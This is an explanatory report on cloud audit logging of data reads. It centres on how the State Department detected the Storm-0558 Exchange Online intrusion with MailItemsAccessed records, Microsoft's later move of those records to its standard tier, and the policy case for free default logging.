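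At the end of November, LastPass told the ICO that there was "at least a possibility" that the intruder had reached personal data. On 15 December, AWS gave LastPass more information, which confirmed that the intruder had copied the backup database. The ICO doesn't say what this information was, or whether LastPass had turned on the AWS logs that dated the theft. Either way, the logs must have included some record of reads, because they linked the stolen keys to copying from a particular bucket over particular dates.

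From that evidence, LastPass knew which database the intruder had copied, so it could work out whose data was in it rather than only warn everybody. In February 2023, it told the ICO that the intruder had taken the email addresses of 1,631,410 people in the UK in readable form, and the encrypted vault contents of 1,216,107.

Even with these records, the ICO said it had no evidence confirming that one person or group carried out both break-ins, and LastPass couldn't tell what the intruder did with the vaults afterwards. LastPass warned customers that the intruder might try to guess their master passwords and decrypt the stolen copies. The intruder could do this offline, where LastPass would have no log of it.

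Thefts from a bucket with no read records are harder to document, partly because the victim may never find out. The organisations that lost email to Storm-0558 in 2023 without having MailItemsAccessed, Microsoft's record of mail reading, were in a similar position. LastPass's first break-in is a more limited comparison, since the missing evidence was on a developer's laptop and not in cloud storage. The intruder had interfered with evidence on the laptop, and its operating system was upgraded on schedule at about the same time. LastPass could count the repositories the intruder copied, but it never established how the intruder got into the laptop or everything they did during the break-in.

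## How a paid mail log exposed the Storm-0558 intrusion

In June 2023, the US State Department discovered that intruders were reading its staff's email in Microsoft's cloud. State's own staff had written a detection rule that raised alerts from MailItemsAccessed, a log of mail reading that Microsoft then sold only in a premium tier. State noticed the intruders before Microsoft or any of the 21 other affected organisations did.

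The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes the case in detail. The Board, a panel of US officials and private-sector security experts, gathered evidence from 20 organisations, including Microsoft and the State Department.

### How the intruders got in

The intruders belonged to Storm-0558, Microsoft's name for a hacking group with ties to the Chinese government. They had a stolen key that Microsoft had created in 2016 to sign tokens, the pieces of data that show a mail service that a user has logged in. With the key, the group could forge tokens. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, such as Hotmail, but a flaw in how Microsoft's software checked tokens let the group also open work mailboxes in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations. Storm-0558 could have entered almost any Exchange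 Online mailbox. It broke into mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, and its victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. It took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. When the Board reported in March 2024, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the group had obtained the key.

### What MailItemsAccessed records

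Exchange Online produces a MailItemsAccessed record when a mail program or protocol accesses the contents of a mailbox. Microsoft says this happens even if nothing indicates that anyone read the message. Microsoft wanted companies to be able to show, after a break-in, that the intruder had not accessed a particular email. This can matter legally, because US organisations that hold patients' health information must report a breach unless they can prove that the intruder didn't get the data.

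The MailItemsAccessed event replaced the older MessageBind event, which covered only administrators' access, according to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *Microsoft Expanded Cloud Logs Implementation Playbook* (2025). MessageBind probably would not have exposed the Storm-0558 intrusion, because the forged tokens made the intruders look like the mailboxes' owners.

Microsoft distinguishes two kinds of access:

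- **Bind** access means opening an individual message, for example in webmail. The record lists the message's identifier, which an investigator can use to find the message itself.
- **Sync** access means copying mail to a computer with the desktop version of Outlook. Listing every message would produce a huge log, so Exchange Online writes one record for the folder and doesn't list the messages in it.

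To keep the number of records down, Exchange Online combines all the bind operations in a two-minute interval into one record, with a count. An intruder who opens 40 emails in webmail within two minutes should produce one record with 40 identifiers. An intruder who uses desktop Outlook to copy an inbox of 9,000 emails should also produce one record, but that record would contain only the folder's name.

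An intruder who syncs a mailbox can disconnect from the internet and read the copied mail without producing further records. Microsoft therefore tells investigators to look at sync records first. If a sync record has the same network address and mail protocol as the intruder's other activity, they should assume that the intruder copied the whole mailbox.

Exchange Online also doesn't log repeat openings of the same message by the same person within an hour, unless the network address, program, session or certain other details differ. An intruder who opens an email ten minutes after its owner should therefore still appear in the log.

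Each record also has an AppId, which identifies the program that opened the mail on the user's behalf. CISA recommends using it to look for unusual activity, and the State Department's rule relied on this kind of information. Another field identifies the login session, which helps investigators separate an intruder's reading from the owner's when both use the same account. Microsoft (2024) later announced two more fields for Exchange's mailbox records, ClientAppId and APIId, to make the records more consistent.

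### The limit of 1,000 records a day

At the time of the intrusion, an intruder who accessed enough mail could temporarily stop the log from recording further access. If a mailbox generated more than 1,000 MailItemsAccessed records in less than 24 hours, Exchange Online stopped producing them for that mailbox for the next 24 hours, according to Microsoft's *Use MailItemsAccessed to investigate compromised accounts*. Other events, such as deletions, still appeared in the log. *How to Report MailItemsAccessed Audit Events*, from Office 365 for IT Pros, a site for system administrators, had already described the limit in March 2020.

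A field called IsThrottled shows when a mailbox has reached the limit. Microsoft advised investigators to assume that the intruder had accessed all the mail in a mailbox if this field was set to "True". Fewer than 1% of mailboxes reached the limit, so CISA suggests treating the resulting gap in the log as a possible sign of an intruder.

Microsoft may have lifted the limit, or may only have stopped describing it. Its page described the limit in August 2025, but the copy from April 2026 has no such passage. Elastic's *M365 Exchange Mailbox Items Accessed Excessively* (2025), a detection rule from a company that makes log-analysis software, was still written as if the limit applied after an update on 10 April 2026. Investigators therefore have good reason to keep checking for it.

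The sources also disagree about what counted towards the 1,000. Microsoft referred to audit records, Office 365 for IT Pros to bind events and Elastic to mailbox items. The difference matters because one record can cover dozens of emails. If Exchange Online always combined a mailbox's bind operations over two-minute intervals as described, bind access alone could have produced at most 720 records a day, too few to reach the limit. If single emails counted, an intruder with a script could have reached it quickly.

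Storm-0558 may have reached the limit in some mailboxes. The Board's figures add up to 13 compromised State Department accounts, so the 60,000 stolen emails would average about 4,600 per account. But the Board doesn't mention the limit, and the group may have spread its downloads over several days.

### The Big Yellow Taxi rule

The State Department had Microsoft's G5 government licences, which included premium audit logging. The department's security operations centre, which monitors its systems for attacks, used the extra records to build its own alerts, including one it called "Big Yellow Taxi".

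The Board describes State's method only in outline, but it has three main steps:

1. The team used MailItemsAccessed and other log entries to list every application that accessed mailboxes in the department.
2. It established a baseline, meaning how each application normally interacted with Exchange Online.
3. It compared new activity with the baseline and raised an alert when something deviated. The alert information included the application's identifier and the mailboxes involved.

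Suppose that for months only desktop Outlook and a phone's mail app have opened an official's mailbox. Then a third application opens 200 of the official's emails. A rule that flags applications new to a mailbox would raise an alert, even though the login is valid and the network address may look ordinary.

Checking which application accessed the mail is useful because intruders can easily change their network address. Storm-0558 sometimes worked through machines near its targets, probably to blend in with legitimate traffic. An alert for logins from unexpected countries might have missed that traffic, and an alert for wrong passwords would have found nothing because the group used tokens that Microsoft's systems accepted.

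This approach can raise false alarms because people change how they read their email for innocent reasons. If the official in the example had started using webmail on a trip, the rule would have raised the same alert. Big Yellow Taxi had produced false positives before June 2023, though the Board doesn't say how many or why. The alerts that month also showed activity that could have been normal.

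State later helped CISA write its playbook, which recommends similar checks. CISA suggests looking for applications that access a mailbox for the first time or access several mailboxes, and for sudden jumps in an application's activity. One of its sample searches charts the number of times each application accesses mail each day. CISA doesn't suggest thresholds for alerts, because what counts as unusual differs between organisations, so a team using the search would still need to learn what is normal for its own staff.

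### From the first alert to the end of the access

On 15 June 2023, State's security team detected anomalies in access to the department's mail systems. The next day, an analyst saw several Big Yellow Taxi alerts. The team rated the event as only moderate but contacted Microsoft the same day. CISA's shorter account puts the detection on 15 June.

The State Department investigated over the holiday weekend with Microsoft's help. By Monday 19 June, it had confirmed the intrusion and identified six compromised accounts. Some belonged to staff supporting Secretary of State Antony Blinken's trip to Beijing that month, which gave investigators an early idea of what the intruders were after. The department responded much faster than LastPass had to the alerts about its copied backups.

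State told the FBI that the intruders had been in its official mailboxes between 13 and 20 June. If that first estimate was right, State noticed them about two days after they arrived. They had been in other organisations' mailboxes for longer. Microsoft dated the start of the campaign to 15 May, but the Board heard that it might have begun earlier, because Microsoft based that date on logs it normally kept for 30 days.

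According to the Board, the intruders accessed six more State accounts between 21 and 24 June, after the department had confirmed the intrusion. State couldn't cancel the Microsoft signing key they were using. Microsoft invalidated it on 24 June and almost immediately saw Storm-0558 try to get back into the same mailboxes by phishing (tricking people into giving up their login details).

Investigators later found a thirteenth compromised State account by analysing a server the intruders had used. The US government had obtained a copy of the server's disk from the hosting company. The Board doesn't explain why State's own records hadn't revealed that account. So even State, which made the best use of the premium log, didn't get a complete record of the intrusion from it.

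The records also didn't show how the intruders had got in. Microsoft first assumed they had stolen passwords or taken over staff devices. It realised only on 26 June, ten days after State's report, that they were forging tokens with its own key. The Board dates this discovery to two days after Microsoft invalidated the key and doesn't explain why that came first.

### What Commerce and the UK victims could find out

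The Board says few, if any, other victims had bought the same logging as State. After identifying victims without the extra logging, Microsoft enabled it for them, but the new records covered only later activity. The table compares three victims or groups of victims, based on the Board's findings.

| | State Department | Commerce Department | UK victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium logging before the intrusion | Yes | No | No |
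| First warning | Its own alerts, 15–16 June | Notice from Microsoft, 23 June | First notice from Microsoft, 19 June |
| Evidence of earlier access | Its own MailItemsAccessed records | Partial logs and other information from Microsoft | Microsoft's account, which British investigators couldn't verify |

Microsoft first gave the Commerce Department 21 June as the date when Storm-0558 accessed and took its data. Audit logs that Microsoft later provided showed that the intruders had got in on 6 June. If Commerce had relied on the first date, it would have overlooked 15 days in which the intruders could have been reading its mail.

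Commerce wanted to check for itself, partly to find out whether the intruders had reached its subordinate bureaus. It turned on G5 logging after the theft, but it couldn't get earlier MailItemsAccessed records because Microsoft didn't collect them for customers without the G5 licence.

Microsoft told Commerce that some of its information came from logs its internal teams used to monitor intruders. Commerce asked for those logs, and Microsoft shared portions of the department's audit logs and a set of network addresses to search for. The Board concluded that Commerce could not fully assess the incident because these data were incomplete. Commerce collected the affected staff's devices and temporarily suspended use of their mailboxes.

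The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) investigated on behalf of the UK victims. Those victims lacked the premium logging, so the NCSC had difficulty verifying what Microsoft said about earlier activity. Microsoft initially reported three affected accounts and later found more. The Board reported that the intruders took an unknown number of emails from the UK organisations.

The NCSC also spent its first two days gathering as many of the victims' devices as it could, because Microsoft's initial advice had led it to suspect that the intruders were stealing tokens from devices, particularly iPhones and iPads. This was wrong, but MailItemsAccessed records might not have ruled it out, since they don't show whether a token was stolen or forged. Microsoft made a similar mistake while investigating State's case.

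Companies that investigate smaller email break-ins face the same problem. TrustedSec, a security consultancy, says that if the victim didn't have the premium licence, investigators can say only that the attacker may have accessed the victim's emails while the account was compromised. Other mailbox records may show that the attacker deleted or otherwise acted on particular messages, but an attacker who only reads messages can avoid leaving those records.

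People with compromised personal accounts depended on Microsoft or the FBI to warn them. Congressman Don Bacon received an email from Microsoft prompting him to change his password. He thought it might be fraudulent, so he changed the password without using the link. About a month later, the FBI told him that somebody had broken into his account. Other victims told the FBI they had thought Microsoft's warnings might be spam.

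### Where CISA's account differs from the Board's

CISA's playbook includes a short history of the intrusion that conflicts with the Board's report on two points.

CISA and the Board differ on when Storm-0558 obtained the key. CISA says it happened late in 2021 but doesn't give a source for the date. The Board found that Microsoft didn't know. Microsoft told the Board that Storm-0558 had broken into its corporate network between April and August 2021, and it thought this break-in was probably connected to the theft of the key. But it had no direct evidence of a link, and August is too early to match CISA's date. The Board interviewed Microsoft about the timing and followed up in writing, so its more cautious answer is better supported.

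CISA and the Board also differ on how Microsoft found the other victims. According to CISA, Microsoft looked for MailItemsAccessed events with unexpected application identifiers. The Board emphasises the stolen key. Once Microsoft had invalidated the key, its own systems no longer signed anything with it, so any token signed with it had to come from the intruders. Microsoft also obtained the intruders' token-signing malware, which helped it search its logs for more of their activity.

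If the Board is right about Commerce, Microsoft never collected MailItemsAccessed records for the department's compromised mailboxes and couldn't have used them to find the intrusion there. CISA's explanation therefore can't cover every victim. Microsoft may have used those records for customers with the premium licence and other evidence for the rest. CISA acknowledges Microsoft's help with the playbook, so its statement may well be true of some victims.

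The State Department's paid mail log led to the first discovery, and Microsoft's investigation after State's report uncovered the other 21 organisations. Microsoft found most of these through evidence that only it had. The victims couldn't have obtained that evidence by buying a better licence.

### CISA's reconstruction of the theft

CISA already had staff at the State Department when the alerts appeared, because State had asked for help looking for hidden intruders. The staff switched to investigating the intrusion, and CISA tried to reproduce what Storm-0558 had done, partly to find out whether a more careful intruder could have stolen the mail without producing the records that exposed the group.

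CISA couldn't forge a token without the stolen key, so it used Outlook Web Access, Microsoft's webmail, to generate tokens similar to Storm-0558's. It then imitated the requests the group had sent to a programming interface to take the email. Investigators who later examined the intruders' tools confirmed that CISA's version was accurate, apart from the forgery. Microsoft also saw the experiment, because CISA ran it from a test account in Microsoft's commercial cloud.

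CISA concluded that the intruders couldn't have avoided producing MailItemsAccessed data, so it could detect similar thefts in future if it had the relevant logs. This suggests that State's detection didn't depend on a mistake by the intruders, and that the same activity in Commerce's mailboxes would have produced records if Commerce had held the licence.

The result applies to the method used in 2023. An intruder with administrator rights might be able to stop the records, because Microsoft documents a command that prevents Exchange Online from logging a chosen user's mailbox actions. Google allows similar exemptions from its Data Access logs. CISA's test also doesn't show whether Exchange Online would have kept producing records after a mailbox reached the daily limit.

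After the intrusion, CISA advised federal agencies to search their logs for unexpected MailItemsAccessed events with irregular application identifiers. Agencies without G5-level logging had no such events to search, so they couldn't check past activity this way.

### Whether State noticed only because it had paid

CISA says that State discovered the activity because it had bought the G5 licence. The alert rule that detected the intruders, Big Yellow Taxi, analysed MailItemsAccessed events, which State couldn't have obtained without the licence's premium logging.

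The Board cautions that "just purchasing the additional logging alone would not have been enough." It heard that few organisations analysed the MailItemsAccessed log in detail because of its volume, and that smaller organisations would struggle to do so. CISA warns that the expanded logs can increase log volume up to tenfold. State had a team to analyse those entries, three years' experience of investigating unusual mailbox access, and an analyst who followed up alerts from a rule that had raised false alarms before.

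The case can't show how much each of these contributed. A good test would compare State with several victims that had the same licence but no special rule. However, few victims, if any, had the licence. According to the Board's evidence, most organisations didn't study the log, so some of them would probably have missed the intruders even with the records.

The Board says Microsoft could probably have detected or stopped the intrusion itself, without State's paid log, if it had checked for tokens that didn't match the way its own systems generated them. Microsoft had also stopped replacing its consumer signing keys in 2021, so no scheduled replacement would have disabled the stolen key. Without State's alert, the intruders might have continued for much longer, though somebody else might eventually have noticed them.

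Microsoft has since moved MailItemsAccessed into its standard tier, and the Board recommended that cloud providers stop charging extra for security logs. The case is stronger evidence that such logs help with investigation than that they help with detection. Detecting Storm-0558 required something like State's rule and staff to act on its alerts, while investigating afterwards mainly required the records. If Commerce had been logging mail reads all along, it could have waited until Microsoft's notice on 23 June to search the log and still had a good chance of finding the 6 June access itself.

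## What Microsoft made free, and which access records are still sold

In 2023 and 2024, Microsoft moved 30 kinds of audit record, including MailItemsAccessed, from the premium tier of Microsoft 365 to the standard one. Customers whose paid licence includes the standard tier get these records at no extra charge. Microsoft still sells longer retention, faster export and some extra detail. The change didn't cover records of file reads in Azure's storage, and Microsoft and other vendors still charge for several other access records.

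### From the announcement to the release

Microsoft announced the change on 19 July 2023, 25 days after it invalidated the signing key that Storm-0558 had stolen. Its announcement, *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility*, promised detailed logs of email access to customers with Audit (Standard), the basic tier of Microsoft 365's audit log. The news site Cybersecurity Dive links the decision to the backlash over the intrusion. But CISA's director, Jen Easterly, said in the announcement that CISA and Microsoft had been working together for over a year, so their work began before the State Department discovered the intrusion. The intrusion may have sped up a change that CISA already wanted.

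In October 2023, Microsoft listed the 30 events. Fifteen come from Teams, six from Viva Engage (a social network for workplaces), five from Stream (a video service), three from Exchange and one from SharePoint, which stores companies' files. Judging by their descriptions, 12 of the 30 record someone opening or retrieving content, such as an email, a chat or a video. The rest mostly cover searches, sent messages, meetings, edits and failed attempts to open something.

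Microsoft also raised the standard tier's default retention from 90 days to 180, but only for records made on or after 17 October 2023. Earlier records kept the 90-day limit, so the last of them expired in mid-January 2024.

The mail events were among the last to arrive. Microsoft released the Stream and Viva Engage events in November 2023, so a company on the standard tier could see who had watched an internal video months before it could see who had read an employee's email. Redmondmag's *Microsoft Purview Audit Standard Perks May Not Arrive Until 2024* (2023) quoted security architect Nathan McNulty, who had noticed that Microsoft's roadmap listed the MailItemsAccessed event for September 2024.

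US federal agencies got the records earlier. In February 2024, after a six-month pilot, CISA announced that Microsoft would turn them on for every civilian agency using the audit log, whatever its licence. Other customers got the remaining 19 events, including MailItemsAccessed, in a public preview that spring. *Increased security visibility through new Standard Logs in Microsoft Purview Audit*, by Microsoft employee arishojaswi (2024), announced in May that the preview was available to all commercial and government customers.

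CISA says the rollout was complete in June 2024, but in January of that year Microsoft told customers it planned to finish the preview by mid-June and the full release by mid-September. CISA's date therefore probably marks the end of the preview, when every eligible customer could get the records. The schedule may also have differed between products, since *Microsoft Purview compliance portal* (2023), Handsontek's copy of a Microsoft roadmap entry, lists general release of the Teams events for June.

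Microsoft's notice gives only the planned schedule, so the full release may have finished earlier or later than mid-September. The exact date matters little now, because a standard customer's records from 2024 have expired unless the customer exported them.

### The standard and premium tiers in 2026

Microsoft's E3 licence for large organisations includes Audit (Standard), and the more expensive E5 licence includes Audit (Premium). G3 and G5 are the government versions. The table compares the two audit tiers in 2026 with the standard tier before the change.

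| | Standard, before the change | Standard, 2026 | Premium, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of mail reading | No | Yes | Yes |
| Default retention | 90 days | 180 days | One year for email, files and sign-ins; 180 days for other services |
| Longest retention available | 90 days | 180 days | Ten years, with another licence for each user |
| Speed of automated export | Basic | Basic | About twice as fast |
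| Sensitivity label in mail records | No | No | Yes |

Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about the most important record, MailItemsAccessed, which logs when someone reads items in a mailbox. The 2026 Microsoft 365 service description still presents it as a benefit of the premium tier, but Microsoft's page on the event says it belongs to Audit (Standard) and is on by default for users with E3 or E5 licences. The second page is more specific and agrees with the 2023 and 2024 announcements. A customer who read only the service description might pay for an upgrade to get a record they already had.

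Longer retention is the most valuable feature Microsoft still sells in this product. If an intruder reads an employee's email on 1 March and the company finds out on 1 August, 153 days later, the standard tier still has the records. If the company finds out on 1 October, 214 days later, it needs the premium tier or its own copy of the records. According to Redmondmag, CISA recommends that government agencies keep logs for a year, twice as long as the standard tier does.

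A company that upgrades its licence in August may not be able to keep its March log records any longer. Microsoft says on one page that it decides how long to keep a record when the record enters the log, and that later licence changes don't affect existing records. On another page, it says that changing licences changes the expiry date, without exempting existing records. A company in the middle of an investigation would be safer exporting the records at once, which it can do with or without the upgrade.

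Retention also depends on each user's licence. If a company buys E5 for 20 executives and E3 for everyone else, it keeps records of activity on the executives' accounts for a year, but on the other accounts for only 180 days. An intruder who gets in through a junior employee's account would leave records that last only 180 days.

The faster export matters mainly to large organisations that copy all their records into a separate monitoring system. Microsoft starts every customer at 2,000 requests a minute and raises the limit according to the number of users and the licence. Customers with E5 or G5 licences get a limit about twice as high as others.

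The only MailItemsAccessed field that Microsoft reserves for premium customers is SensitivityLabel, which holds a message's confidentiality label. An investigator without it could find each message by its identifier and check the label there. The State Department's Big Yellow Taxi rule relied on the application's identifier and mailbox names. Neither is on Microsoft's list of premium fields, so a standard customer should be able to build a similar rule if it has the staff.

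Microsoft withholds more from the Teams records, including a field called AppAccessContext, which, judging by its name, describes the application that accessed a chat. The 2026 list of premium fields also includes three fields for sent Teams messages that the May 2024 list did not.

### Why the mail record can still be missing

A standard customer entitled to these records may lack them simply because nobody has turned on the audit log. Microsoft turns it on automatically for most organisations, but not for those with Microsoft 365 Business Basic, Business Standard or Business Premium, according to its instructions for turning auditing on and off. The same applies to some free trials of the enterprise licences. CISA said in January 2025 that these licences would have auditing on by default in the future, but Microsoft's 2026 instructions still tell customers to turn it on themselves.

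The change takes effect within an hour and costs nothing extra. But a small company has to know that the change is needed, and small companies are the least likely to employ someone who reads Microsoft's audit documentation.

Even then, the company may not get records of mail reading. Microsoft says MailItemsAccessed is on by default for E3 and E5 users, and doesn't mention the small-business licences. CISA describes the expanded logs as going to customers with E3 or G3 and above. It suggests that any customer can check by searching the log for a user's recent MailItemsAccessed records. If the user has been reading email all week and the search finds nothing, the records aren't being made.

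The test is more reliable than the settings that administrators can display. Exchange Online always shows "True" for whether auditing is enabled on a particular mailbox, because Microsoft has fixed the displayed value. For the organisation as a whole, one of Microsoft's command-line tools shows the correct value and another always shows "False".

A second gap affects mailboxes with customised audit settings. Exchange Online has separate default lists of actions to record for the mailbox's owner, people the owner has given access, and administrators. When Microsoft adds an action to a default list, mailboxes that follow the list start recording it automatically, but Microsoft warns on its mailbox auditing page that customised mailboxes don't.

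When Microsoft moved MailItemsAccessed to the standard tier in 2024, mailboxes with a customized list of logged owner actions didn't start recording what their owners read. For example, an administrator might have added sign-ins, which the default list leaves out, to the owner's list for every mailbox in 2021. An intruder using a stolen password, or a forged token like Storm-0558's, looks like the owner, so that company would lack records of what the intruder read, while a company that had never changed the settings would have them.

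The administrator can restore the default list, which removes the earlier customisation, or add MailItemsAccessed to each mailbox by hand. Adding it by hand keeps the customisation, but the administrator will also have to add any new events Microsoft releases later.

Two of the 30 events record what a user typed into the search bar in Outlook or SharePoint. CISA considers them useful because they can show what an intruder was looking for. A search for "payroll" suggests fraud, and a search for the name of a secret project suggests espionage. But both events are off by default, and in Microsoft's setup guide, administrators enable them with a separate command for each user.

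CISA points out that the command also removes the mailbox owner from the default list. The mailbox keeps recording its current events, including MailItemsAccessed, but won't automatically start recording new ones. A company that follows the official instructions for one kind of record can therefore miss the next kind that Microsoft makes free.

Some reads are outside the default log on every licence:

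- Mailboxes belonging to Microsoft 365 Groups, which teams use to share messages, record deletions and some sending, but MailItemsAccessed isn't on their list and customers can't add to it.
- Exchange Online can record when someone opens an attachment, but doesn't by default.
- Some multinationals store mailboxes in several regions. If an employee in one region opens a shared mailbox in another, the shared mailbox's log doesn't record it.

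An intruder with enough authority can also turn the log off. Microsoft records who changed the setting, when, and from which network address. A company that checks for that entry might notice the intruder, but would have no log of what the intruder read afterwards.

### The logs Microsoft lost in September 2024

In September 2024, around the time Microsoft had planned to finish the release, it failed to collect some customers' logs for more than two weeks. Business Insider first reported the failure. According to Stewart's *Microsoft tells customers it lost log data for key security products*, Microsoft blamed a bug in its internal monitoring agents, the programs that upload log data. It said the agents malfunctioned between 2 and 19 September and that no intruder was involved.

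Microsoft detected the problem on 5 September and worked around it by restarting the agents or the servers they ran on, according to Petri's *Microsoft Loses Over Two Weeks of Security Logs for Cloud Services*. Some gaps lasted longer than Microsoft's dates suggest. The cloud security company Mitiga lists incomplete sign-in records in Entra, Microsoft's identity management service, and incomplete diagnostic logs in Azure Monitor, both until 3 October. Another service lost so many usage records that Microsoft undercharged customers.

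The affected products included Purview, which provides the Microsoft 365 audit log. None of the reports mentions MailItemsAccessed records among those lost, and Mitiga refers to Purview only in connection with the missing sign-in records. Losing sign-in records alone could hinder an investigation into stolen email, because investigators use them to work out when and from where an intruder got into an account.

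The diagnostic logs that Azure customers pay to export were also incomplete for about four weeks. The affected logs may have included records of reads from Azure storage, though Mitiga doesn't specify.

Microsoft said it had told all the affected customers. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, said he knew of two that had lost data without being told, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Mitiga advised companies that hadn't heard from Microsoft not to assume they were unaffected, and to check their own copies of the logs for a drop in volume. Mitiga sells log storage, so it benefits when customers worry about this, but the check is sensible. A company that searched its logs only in Microsoft's portal would have had no separate copy to check.

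Microsoft fixed the fault by reversing a change to the service. It also planned to monitor the health of its logging systems and fill gaps in how it tested them. It could not recreate entries that its agents had failed to collect. If a company finds no sign of an intruder in its exported logs from those weeks, that is weaker evidence that there was no intruder than the same result would be for most other months.

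### What customers still pay for

All 30 events that Microsoft made free come from Microsoft 365, and the only SharePoint event among them records searches. None comes from Azure, so a company that keeps model weights in Azure's object storage still has to turn on and pay for StorageRead records.

Microsoft divides records of how employees use AI tools in a similar way. The standard tier includes records of interactions with Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Outlook and Teams, if the company has bought Copilot. To audit the use of other AI applications, a company has to enable pay-as-you-go billing. These applications include Copilot Studio, which companies use to build their own assistants, and other vendors' AI applications that the company has connected.

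Snowflake and Salesforce also charge more for their fuller records. A company on a cheaper Snowflake edition is in much the same position as the Commerce Department was in 2023. Salesforce deletes its free event logs after a day, so a company that discovers a theft on Monday has already lost Saturday's records. Microsoft now includes considerably more logging in its standard tier than either company does.

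Microsoft also charges for Customer Lockbox, a feature that tells customers when a Microsoft engineer wants to see their data and requires the engineer to get their permission first. Engineers fix most problems without opening customers' files or email, but sometimes need to look at the content to find the cause. Microsoft's service description lists Customer Lockbox only for E5-level licences and certain add-ons, and an administrator has to turn it on.

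If a company reports missing calendar entries, a Microsoft engineer may need to open a manager's mailbox to investigate. With Lockbox, the company can approve or reject the engineer's request for access. A company with E3 licences must buy an add-on to get Lockbox. Lockbox mainly controls access, and Microsoft doesn't promise in the service description to list the messages the engineer opened after the company agreed.

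Nor would Lockbox have warned anyone about Storm-0558, because the group got into mailboxes without a Microsoft engineer's help.

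## Should access records be free and on by default?

The case for making read records free and automatic is strong when sensitive data is read at most a few million times a day. AWS customers pay about $30 a month to record a million reads a day. The case is weaker for very busy storage, where recording every read could cost a customer hundreds of thousands of dollars a month. US agencies have called on cloud providers to supply these records free but have not required it.

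### What the Review Board and CISA asked for

After Storm-0558, the Cyber Safety Review Board made two recommendations about customers' logs. In Recommendation 4, it observed that some cloud providers offered detailed logging only as part of a paid package, as Microsoft had until recently, and wrote: "This course of business should stop." It wanted security logging to be a core part of every cloud service, so that customers could detect, prevent or quantify an intrusion. It accepted that many customers would still need to buy tools to analyse the logs.

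Recommendation 10 is more specific. The Board wanted providers to join a task force led by CISA and adopt a minimum standard for default audit logging. The standard would have at least these features:

- All access to customers' business data in the cloud produces logs, including access by the provider itself.
- Customers can get the logs at no additional charge.
- The provider keeps them for at least six months by default.

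To meet this standard for S3, AWS would have to record every download in CloudTrail by default and stop charging for data events. It would have to keep the entries for about twice the 90 days it now keeps management events, and show customers when an AWS engineer opened one of their files. Microsoft's 2024 change brought its mail log close to this standard, but its records of reads in Azure storage still fall far short.

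The Board didn't define "business data". A contract clearly counts, but the logo on a company's website may not, even if both are in the same bucket. It also didn't say whether every read needs its own entry or a summary would be enough. These details would largely determine the cost, and the Board left them to the task force.

CISA had already taken a similar position in its Secure by Design guide, written with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from other countries. The guide, republished in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Overview*, recommends that cloud services generate and store "security-related logs at no additional charge". It also recommends that products log security events by default, because many customers may not understand the value of logs until after an incident. But it leaves manufacturers to work out which events to log and how long to keep the logs, at a cost that works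 for them, so a provider could follow this advice without recording every read.

CISA and FBI's nonbinding *Product Security Bad Practices* (2025) comes closer to the Board's position. It classes a product that serves critical infrastructure as dangerous if the basic version doesn't give customers enough evidence to investigate common intrusions. That evidence has to include records of access to business data, which cloud providers should keep for at least six months at no extra charge.

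### The argument step by step

The argument for free default records rests on four premises:

1. Without read records, customers often can't detect a theft or work out what the thief took.
2. Customers who have to turn the records on, or pay for them, often go without.
3. Providers can supply the records for less than their absence costs customers.
4. The cost is tolerable, whoever ends up paying it.

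These premises support two separate changes. Providers should turn logging on by default if customers go without records because they never think about it, and should lower the price if customers know about logging but can't afford it. Providers can make one change without the other. AWS, for example, delivers S3 server access logs without charge, but customers still have to turn them on.

### Investigating a theft without read records

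Two accounts by AWS specialists describe what happens when the records are missing. In tecRacer's *CloudTrail Data Events* (2021), investigators established that an attacker had access to every S3 bucket in an account, but they couldn't check what the attacker had downloaded. In cloudonaut's *AWS CloudTrail*, someone had leaked AWS credentials. The logs showed that nobody had used the credentials to change the company's systems, but not whether anybody had used them to download sensitive files.

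In both cases, the investigators knew about the intrusion or the leak without read records, but they couldn't measure the damage. That uncertainty can be expensive. According to SC Media, if a company can't confirm from its logs which data an attacker accessed, several disclosure rules require it to assume that the attacker may have seen everything within reach. If a stolen key opened 40 buckets and the thief emptied one, the company might have to warn the people whose data was in all 40.

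The premise is weaker for detection, because a customer may notice a large theft in other ways. AWS's *The anatomy of ransomware event targeting data residing in Amazon S3* describes a metric for data sent from S3 to the internet, which AWS turns on by default and ties to its billing reports. A sudden jump of several terabytes would show up there, but the theft of a few hundred contracts probably wouldn't. Threat-detection services such as GuardDuty can also raise alerts.

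Some evidence suggests that read records also help with detection. The Board reported that MailItemsAccessed had made it possible to detect state-backed intrusions into Exchange Online other than Storm-0558. It didn't say how many or describe them, so we can't tell how often a customer with the log would catch an intruder.

### How many customers turn logging on

Figures on how many customers turn on logging are scarce and come from companies that sell cloud security. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, found that 71% of S3 buckets worldwide did not have logging enabled. The share was 70% in the Americas and 77% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

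Another company, Dig, examined sensitive buckets and found that two-thirds had logging enabled, according to BetaNews' *Cloud storage vulnerable to ransomware attacks*. The two companies' results are compatible if customers take more care with sensitive data, but the companies may also have examined different kinds of customers or counted different kinds of logging.

Dig's figure is better evidence for the premise. Many of the buckets in Unit 42's count may hold website images or temporary files, and their owners may have sensibly decided not to log them. Leaving a sensitive bucket unlogged is harder to justify.

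Neither figure distinguishes CloudTrail data events from server access logs. Security tools commonly check for server access logs, and AWS charges only for storing them. If Unit 42 checked for those logs, price can't be the main reason that 71% of buckets had no logging. A more likely explanation would be that logging is off by default, and making data events free without turning them on might change little.

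Customers also get mixed advice. An older version of the CIS benchmark for AWS included an item on logging reads, described in Tenable's *Ensure that object-level logging for read events is enabled for S3 buckets*, but it was in the stricter Level 2, as was the item for Azure.

In the Storm-0558 case, few victims, if any, had bought the premium mail log, even though the victims included government agencies with valuable mail and professional security staff. This supports the premise for records that customers have to buy, but less so for a setting that a customer could turn on for $30 a month.

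Even organisations ordered to keep logs have struggled to do so. In 2021, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told US federal agencies, in memorandum M-21-31, which logs to collect and how long to keep them. Agencies were supposed to reach the highest of four logging levels by August 2023. That December, the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported that only three of 23 agencies had done so and 17 were still at the lowest level.

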